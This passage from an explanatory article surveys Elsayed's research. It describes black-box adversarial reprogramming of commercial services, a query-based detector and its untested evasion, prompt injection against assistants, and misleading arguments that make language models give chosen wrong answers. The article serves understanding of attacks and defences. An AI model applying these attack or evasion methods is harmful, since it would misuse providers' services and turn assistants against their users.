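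Later work removed the need for access to the network's parameters. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) showed this for text in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*. Words can't be altered by adding small numbers to them, so their program is a lookup table that replaces each item of the attacker's text with a word the victim network knows, depending on the neighbouring items. They used it to make a network trained to sort questions by topic classify surnames by origin. The surnames became mostly meaningless strings of words, though "who" tended to appear when the attacker wanted the category for questions about people. Accuracy across 15 combinations ranged from 84% to almost 100% with white-box access, and from 69% to 95% when the network returned only its chosen label.

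Reprogramming a network has no purpose if the input map takes as much computation as a new classifier. Neekhara and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer network, about as simple as their program, to do the same tasks directly. All the white-box attacks and 12 of the 15 black-box ones outperformed it, which shows that the victim network contributed to the attacks' performance. But ordinary classifiers trained for these tasks did about as well as the best attacks or better, and an attacker with enough labelled examples to train a program could train one of those instead.

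For images, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, replaced the gradient with an estimate. They change the program slightly in a random direction, query the service again, and check whether the loss has gone up or down. Averaging over many random directions gives an approximate gradient but takes many queries. A single step with 50 directions and 20 images takes 1,020. In a harmless demonstration, they reprogrammed two live commercial services, Clarifai and Microsoft Custom Vision, to classify autism from maps of brain connectivity, for less than $24 in total.

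A defender can look for the many similar queries these attacks involve. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested a detector that stores each user's queries in compressed form and compares every new query with the 50 most similar stored ones. If the new query is too close to them on average, the detector flags the user, and the provider can block the account. The detector could raise at most one alarm for every 51 queries, and it raised 83% to 97% of the possible alarms during attacks that took about 44,000 to 134,000 queries. An attacker who lost an account at each alarm would need roughly 800 to 2,300 accounts.

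Transfer reduces the number of queries needed. If the attacker first builds the program on a similar public network and uses the target only to refine it, 4,680 queries can be enough. The detector then raised between 68% and 89% of the possible alarms, and as few as 73 in total. The team fairly calls the defence a deterrent. They did not test it against an attacker who knows about it and spaces out or disguises the queries, and they assumed unlimited memory for storing queries.

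Neither this study of defences nor a later survey, *Neural Network Reprogrammability* by Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), describes a malicious attack of the original kind on a live service. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because providers might not notice or publicise such an attack, but given the costs above, an attacker has little reason to try one.

### A cheap way to adapt models

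The technique has had more success as a tool for legitimate users. Fine-tuning, the usual way to give a network a new task, adjusts the network's parameters on new examples, but a small number of examples isn't enough to set so many parameters reliably. Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed ImageNet classifiers for three medical tasks where data is scarce (autism, eye damage from diabetes, and skin cancer). This was considerably more accurate than fine-tuning, even without access to the parameters. They improved accuracy further by assigning several ImageNet labels to each diagnosis and averaging the labels' scores.

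Researchers now usually call this model reprogramming, or visual reprogramming for images. Englert and Lazić list applications to molecule toxicity, DNA sequences and time series. Ye and colleagues see a major advantage in the fact that the number of values to learn depends mainly on input and output size, and hardly at all on model size. But a learned program rarely works on a different model, and the approach works best when the model already has the abilities the new task requires.

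Reprogramming a network may not require much of a program. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) notes that recent methods commonly train for hundreds of passes through the data, and asks whether this is necessary. In one comparison on the same network, a better way of interpreting the untouched network's responses outperformed a weaker output map combined with long training of the input pattern. Elsayed and colleagues had fixed the output map arbitrarily and relied entirely on the program, which made for a striking demonstration of an attack but was an inefficient way to adapt a model.

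### Prompting and prompt injection

Ye and colleagues place reprogramming in the same family as prompting, the practice of directing a language model with written instructions or examples. They describe every member of the family with one formula:

f′(x) = O(f(I(x)))

Here f is the fixed model, I changes the input, and O interprets the output. In the counting example, I adds the border and O looks up which count "white shark" stands for. In ordinary prompting, I puts an instruction in front of the text, and O may do nothing because the model already replies in words. Prompt tuning falls between the two, since an algorithm learns a string of numbers to insert ahead of the model's internal representation of the text.

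The formula captures a real similarity, since the input determines which task a fixed model performs in all these cases. It doesn't show that the mechanism is the same, and Ye and colleagues say there is still no general theory of when or why reprogramming works. The abilities also have different origins, because developers train language models to follow instructions but didn't train Inception V3 to count squares.

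The same security problem arises in prompt injection attacks, in which someone adds instructions that make a model depart from its intended task. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the attacker's problem as finding the addition, within a complexity limit, that makes an undesirable response most probable. This closely resembles the objective for an adversarial example, with text in place of pixels and the complexity limit in place of epsilon.

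Images can carry such attacks too. *AVERT* (2026) proposes a defence for models that answer questions about pictures. It considers an attacker who optimises one small image perturbation over many questions so that the model gives them all the same answer, chosen by the attacker. Like an adversarial program, the perturbation has to work for many inputs, but it forces a fixed answer, whereas an adversarial program makes the model compute a new answer for each input.

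Elsayed and colleagues also warned that attackers might turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots. Their experiments gave little support for this, because a classifier that returns one label has no messages to read or send, and the attack gives no access to the computer running the classifier. They were extrapolating to more flexible networks that did not yet run everyday assistants. The later evidence comes from language models. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on language-model assistants already in production as practical and dangerous. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025) covers attacks that insert advertisements into a model's output, and attributes prompt injection to models' difficulty in telling legitimate instructions from malicious input.

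These attacks also harm the user rather than the service provider. In the original scheme, the attacker is a customer who misuses a service at the provider's expense. An assistant that reads email or web pages takes in text from strangers while acting for its user, so a stranger's instructions can make it act against that user, without training a program.

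## Work on more reliable vision and language models

Besides attacking networks, Elsayed has worked on making them more reliable. During his residency at Google, he helped develop a training method that keeps small changes to an input from changing the network's answer. He later worked on new designs for vision networks and contributed to two studies of how language models come to give false answers.

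### Training with a larger margin

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each category. The decision boundary between two categories is where they get equal scores. If an image lies close to a boundary, a small perturbation can move it across. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) trained networks to keep images further from these boundaries.

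The distance from an example to the decision boundary is its margin. (Strictly, the paper uses the word for the smallest such distance in the training set.) If an image has a margin of 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, no perturbation with an epsilon below 5 can change the network's answer. In a linear model the boundary is flat and the distance is easy to calculate. In a deep network the boundary can curve in any of hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and nobody can feasibly compute the exact distance. The team therefore used a first-order approximation, which treats the scores as if they changed at a constant rate around the image:

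distance ≈ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖_q

Here fᵢ(x) is the score of category i for image x, and ∇fᵢ(x) is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The top of the fraction is one category's lead over the other, and the bottom is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can reduce that lead. q depends on how one measures distance. For a limit on each pixel, like epsilon, q is 1, and the bottom is the sum of the absolute differences between the two gradients. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 3 points and this sum is 0.6. Changing every pixel value by 1 in the most harmful direction reduces the lead by 0.6 points, so a change of 5 produces a tie.

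For each image with true category y and a rival category i, the training loss is

max(0, γ + (fᵢ(x) − f_y(x)) / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖_q)

where γ is the margin that the developer wants. If γ is 8, an image 10 units from the boundary on the correct side costs nothing, one 5 units away costs 3, and one 5 units away on the wrong side costs 13. Dividing by the gradient matters because a network could double every lead just by doubling all its scores. That would double the gradients too, and the boundary would stay where it was.

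The same formula works inside the network. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, which is all that the remaining layers receive, so one can treat that list as the example and use the gradient with respect to it to estimate how far it would have to move to produce a tie. In the team's tests, networks trained with a margin at several layers did better than those with a margin at the input only.

| Test | Dataset | Ordinary training | Large-margin training |
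|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of training labels replaced with wrong ones | MNIST | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| Black-box attack | MNIST | 67% | 90% |
| White-box attack with a single step | ImageNet | 33% | 44% |

The wrong labels were spread over nine other digits, so the correct label was still the most common one for each digit, which helps explain why both methods had high accuracy with noisy labels. When the team cut the MNIST training set to 68 images, the best large-margin network was about 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the network trained the ordinary way. With all the data and correct labels, the two methods were about equally accurate (99.4% on MNIST and 78% on ImageNet). The large-margin method made training 20% to 60% slower, but the finished network ran at the same speed.

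No single version did best on every test. The version that measured distance by the largest change to any pixel resisted attacks on MNIST best, but did slightly worse than ordinary training when labels were noisy. Adversarial training also helped against attacks, but not with noisy labels or scarce data.

The attack results need some caution because training increases an estimate of the margin, which may be wrong where the boundary curves sharply. All the attacks also used gradients, which the training changes, so a white-box attack could fail because the gradients had become misleading, even if the boundary had not moved. The black-box results are more reassuring here because those attacks used the gradients of an ordinary network. Even so, the 44% accuracy on ImageNet is far below the network's 78% on clean photographs.

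### Filters that vary and objects that persist

Google Research says one of Elsayed's aims is to design better models with inspiration from neuroscience. *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (Elsayed, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) is an example. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, but the brain has no direct mechanism for sharing connection strengths across the visual field. Using separate filters for every position usually makes a network less accurate, because it then has too many parameters to learn from typical datasets.

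The team built a layer that allows anything in between. It learns a small number K of filter sets, F₁ to F_K, and mixes them at each position (i, j):

F(i,j) = w₁(i,j) F₁ + … + w_K(i,j) F_K

The weights w are also learned. With two sets of filters, for example, the layer might use mostly one set near the top of a landscape, where the sky is, and mostly the other near the bottom. On CIFAR-10, a small ordinary convolutional network scored 78.8%. Using separate filters at every position in its last layer reduced this to 71.9%, while the new layer raised it to 82.7%. However, an ordinary network with more filters reached 82.4%, and on ImageNet such a network matched or beat the new design. The experiments support the idea that using identical filters everywhere is too restrictive, but they give little practical reason to use the new layer.

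Elsayed also worked on networks that represent objects separately. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAVi, which follows several objects through a video. SAVi describes the scene using a fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers. In every frame, the slots compete for each part of the image. Their shares of a part add up to 1, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others, which pushes different slots towards different objects. Each slot then updates its description from its share of the image, and another component predicts the slots' contents for the next frame.

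SAVi is trained without labels showing which pixels belong together. It learns to predict optical flow, which is how each part of the picture moves between frames, and pixels that move together are likely to belong to one object. It also receives a hint about where each object is in the first frame, such as a box around it. The team measured the overlap between predicted and true outlines as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. On synthetic videos of simple shapes, SAVi reached about 72%, compared with 50% for the best existing method tested. On more realistic videos it reached 46%, compared with 51% for one of the existing methods.

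Optical flow does not reveal a parked car filmed by a stationary camera, and if the camera moves, the whole picture moves with it. *SAVi++* (Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) therefore trained the network to predict depth as well, the distance from the camera to each point. It also used a larger image-processing component and randomly cropped the training videos. On synthetic videos with a moving camera and many stationary objects, overlap rose from 30.7% to 47.1%. The method also worked on real driving videos, using only sparse distance measurements from a car's laser sensor. There its boxes overlapped the true ones by 49.7%, compared with 44.3% for leaving the first frame's boxes in place and 67.6% for a network trained on the correct boxes.

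None of these three papers is about safety or tests adversarial examples. The link to robustness comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who suggested that representing objects separately may help. The SAVi and SAVi++ papers did not test this suggestion.

### Misleading arguments about simple sums

Elsayed later worked on language models. He helped conceive and write *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (Freeman, Culp et al., 2023), which tests whether a misleading argument can make a model get a simple sum wrong.

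The researchers chose arithmetic because alignment, or making a model behave as people want, is hard to test when people disagree about what they want. An arithmetic problem has one correct answer, which a program can check thousands of times. But the problem is still posed in ordinary language, which gives an attacker many ways to mislead the model. Because the standard is clear, a wrong answer is clearly a failure, though a model that passes the test could still behave badly where people dispute the right answer.

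In the attack, one model writes an argument for a particular wrong answer, and the researchers insert it into a question for a second model, the target. They keep the argument if the target gives the wrong answer, and otherwise try another. The arguments mostly offer false reasons or assertions, unlike the indirect instructions used in prompt injection. They are in readable English, and finding them requires no access to the target's parameters.

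The tests covered versions of PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Claude 2, and the attacks fooled all of them at least some of the time. GPT-4 wrote the most effective arguments across targets, and the Claude models were the most resistant. Within the PaLM 2 family, larger models were not clearly harder to fool. Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong answer, were almost as easy as causing any error at all. Larger errors were often easier to produce than smaller ones, which the researchers could not explain.

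They then used reinforcement learning to harden a version of PaLM 2, rewarding it for answering correctly despite the arguments. This made it much more resistant to most attacks, including some hand-written types that were not used in training. In one test, where the researchers repeated a false answer in the prompt, the original model quickly favoured that answer, while the hardened one did so only after thousands of copies. But one philosophical style of argument still worked, and small changes to the end of a question could make an attack succeed or fail.

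After about 1,000 training steps, hardening also made the model much worse at copying text or equations when it had only two examples to follow. The model got considerably worse at two unrelated tasks, one of which was identifying films from emoji, but its performance on arithmetic word problems did not change. The copying failures began while accuracy on the adversarial sums was still improving, so a developer would have to choose between a little more resistance and better performance on other tasks.

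Another defence leaves the model unchanged and has a second model revise its answer. The second model receives the question, the answer and a short list of rules, including to stick to facts and disregard details that contradict its existing knowledge. With this step, an unhardened PaLM 2 model did almost as well as a hardened one. However, the reviser was a larger model that also saw the question, so some of the gain may have come from a stronger model doing the arithmetic. Revision takes extra time and computation, and it made the hardened model do worse, which the researchers could not explain.

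### How well do newer models resist misleading context?

The 2023 scores are out of date. The two studies below show that misleading context is still a problem, though they did not repeat the arithmetic attacks. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 3,500 questions about mathematics, history and five scientific subjects. Each prompt presents a false rule and several worked examples that apply it. For example, a prompt might describe somebody's private theory that heavy objects fall faster, apply it to three objects, and then ask how long a real object would take to fall.

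Of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that matched either reality or the false rule, 55.08% matched reality. The other five models ranged from 44.78% for Kimi K3 to 13.56% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The comparison did not include any Claude model or OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

This weakness differs from the one Freeman and colleagues tested. Developers want models to learn patterns from examples, and the prompts contain no explicit statement that the rule is false, so a model may have the right knowledge but treat the examples as instructions for how to answer. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, removing the worked examples raised the share of realistic answers by about 30 percentage points, compared with about 8 points for removing only the statement of the rule.

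Li and colleagues also trained models on matched pairs of prompts, where the examples' rule applied in only one of the two. On average, this improved the models' accuracy on the misleading questions by 9.2% and their general ability to learn from examples by 5.8%. This is encouraging because hardening had side effects in 2023. Training a model on when to use context may work better than only training it to resist.

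False statements can also mislead a model without any examples. In *MisleadQA* (October 2026), Wang, Chu and colleagues tested six open models on questions about matters such as minimum wages and film awards. When they added one false statement to a question that a model had answered correctly on its own, the model switched 75.4% of the time to the wrong answer that the statement supported. A true statement about the wrong year, place or person had the same effect 29.3% of the time.

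Adding a correct statement reduced these figures to 21.0% and 0.9%. The order made a large difference for false statements. Models chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when the false statement came first, but only 3.9% when the correct one did. Instructing models to use only applicable context reduced errors, mainly because they declined to answer more often, but they also gave fewer correct answers.

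The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest systems. It is also often reasonable for a model to follow a document, since its memory of a minimum wage may be wrong or out of date. Arithmetic gives a cleaner test because no document could make 2 + 2 equal 5.

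### Hallucination and model size

Language models also state falsehoods when nobody is trying to mislead them. Elsayed was a core contributor to *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024), which studies this problem. The paper is the most recent safety-related work in the bibliography *Gamaleldin F. Elsayed*, which may be incomplete.

When a model gives a wrong date of birth, it is usually unclear whether the right date was missing from its training data, the model failed to memorise it, or the model learned a wrong one. The researchers removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each have a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. They gave each model a subject and relation and asked for the object. If the answer matched none of the objects listed for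 that pair in the training data, they counted it as a hallucination.

The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. With a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training led to fewer hallucinations. Adding facts led to more hallucinations, because each fact appeared only once in the data and the models had more to memorise. Even the largest model, trained for longest on about 6.5 million facts, gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. Reaching that rate required a model about ten times larger than the standard guidance of the time recommended for that amount of data, and at least 20 passes through the data. That much repetition could also make the model less accurate on facts it had not seen, and every model was wrong on those at least half the time.

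Making the model always choose its most probable answer reduced the 5% to about 1.5%. But the model then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper. These percentages would not apply directly to commercial models, which are much larger and learn from text that repeats many facts.

The team also trained detectors to recognise hallucinations from either the finished answer or the model's internal activity. The detectors were more accurate on larger models, but accuracy is misleading when hallucinations are rare. If a model hallucinates 5% of the time, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time. The researchers therefore looked at precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of hallucinations caught). A score based on both was lower for larger models, and they concluded that hallucinations become harder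 to detect as models grow.

The study does not establish that a larger model's mistakes are harder to recognise in themselves. Hron and colleagues say their summary score does not depend on how common hallucinations are, but precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does. If half of 1,000 answers were hallucinations, a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers would raise 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones. If only 50 were hallucinations, it would raise 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, even though each hallucination was as easy to recognise as before. The detectors for larger models also had fewer hallucinations to learn from. Users of the better model would still have a practical problem, because more than half of the alarms in the second case would be false.
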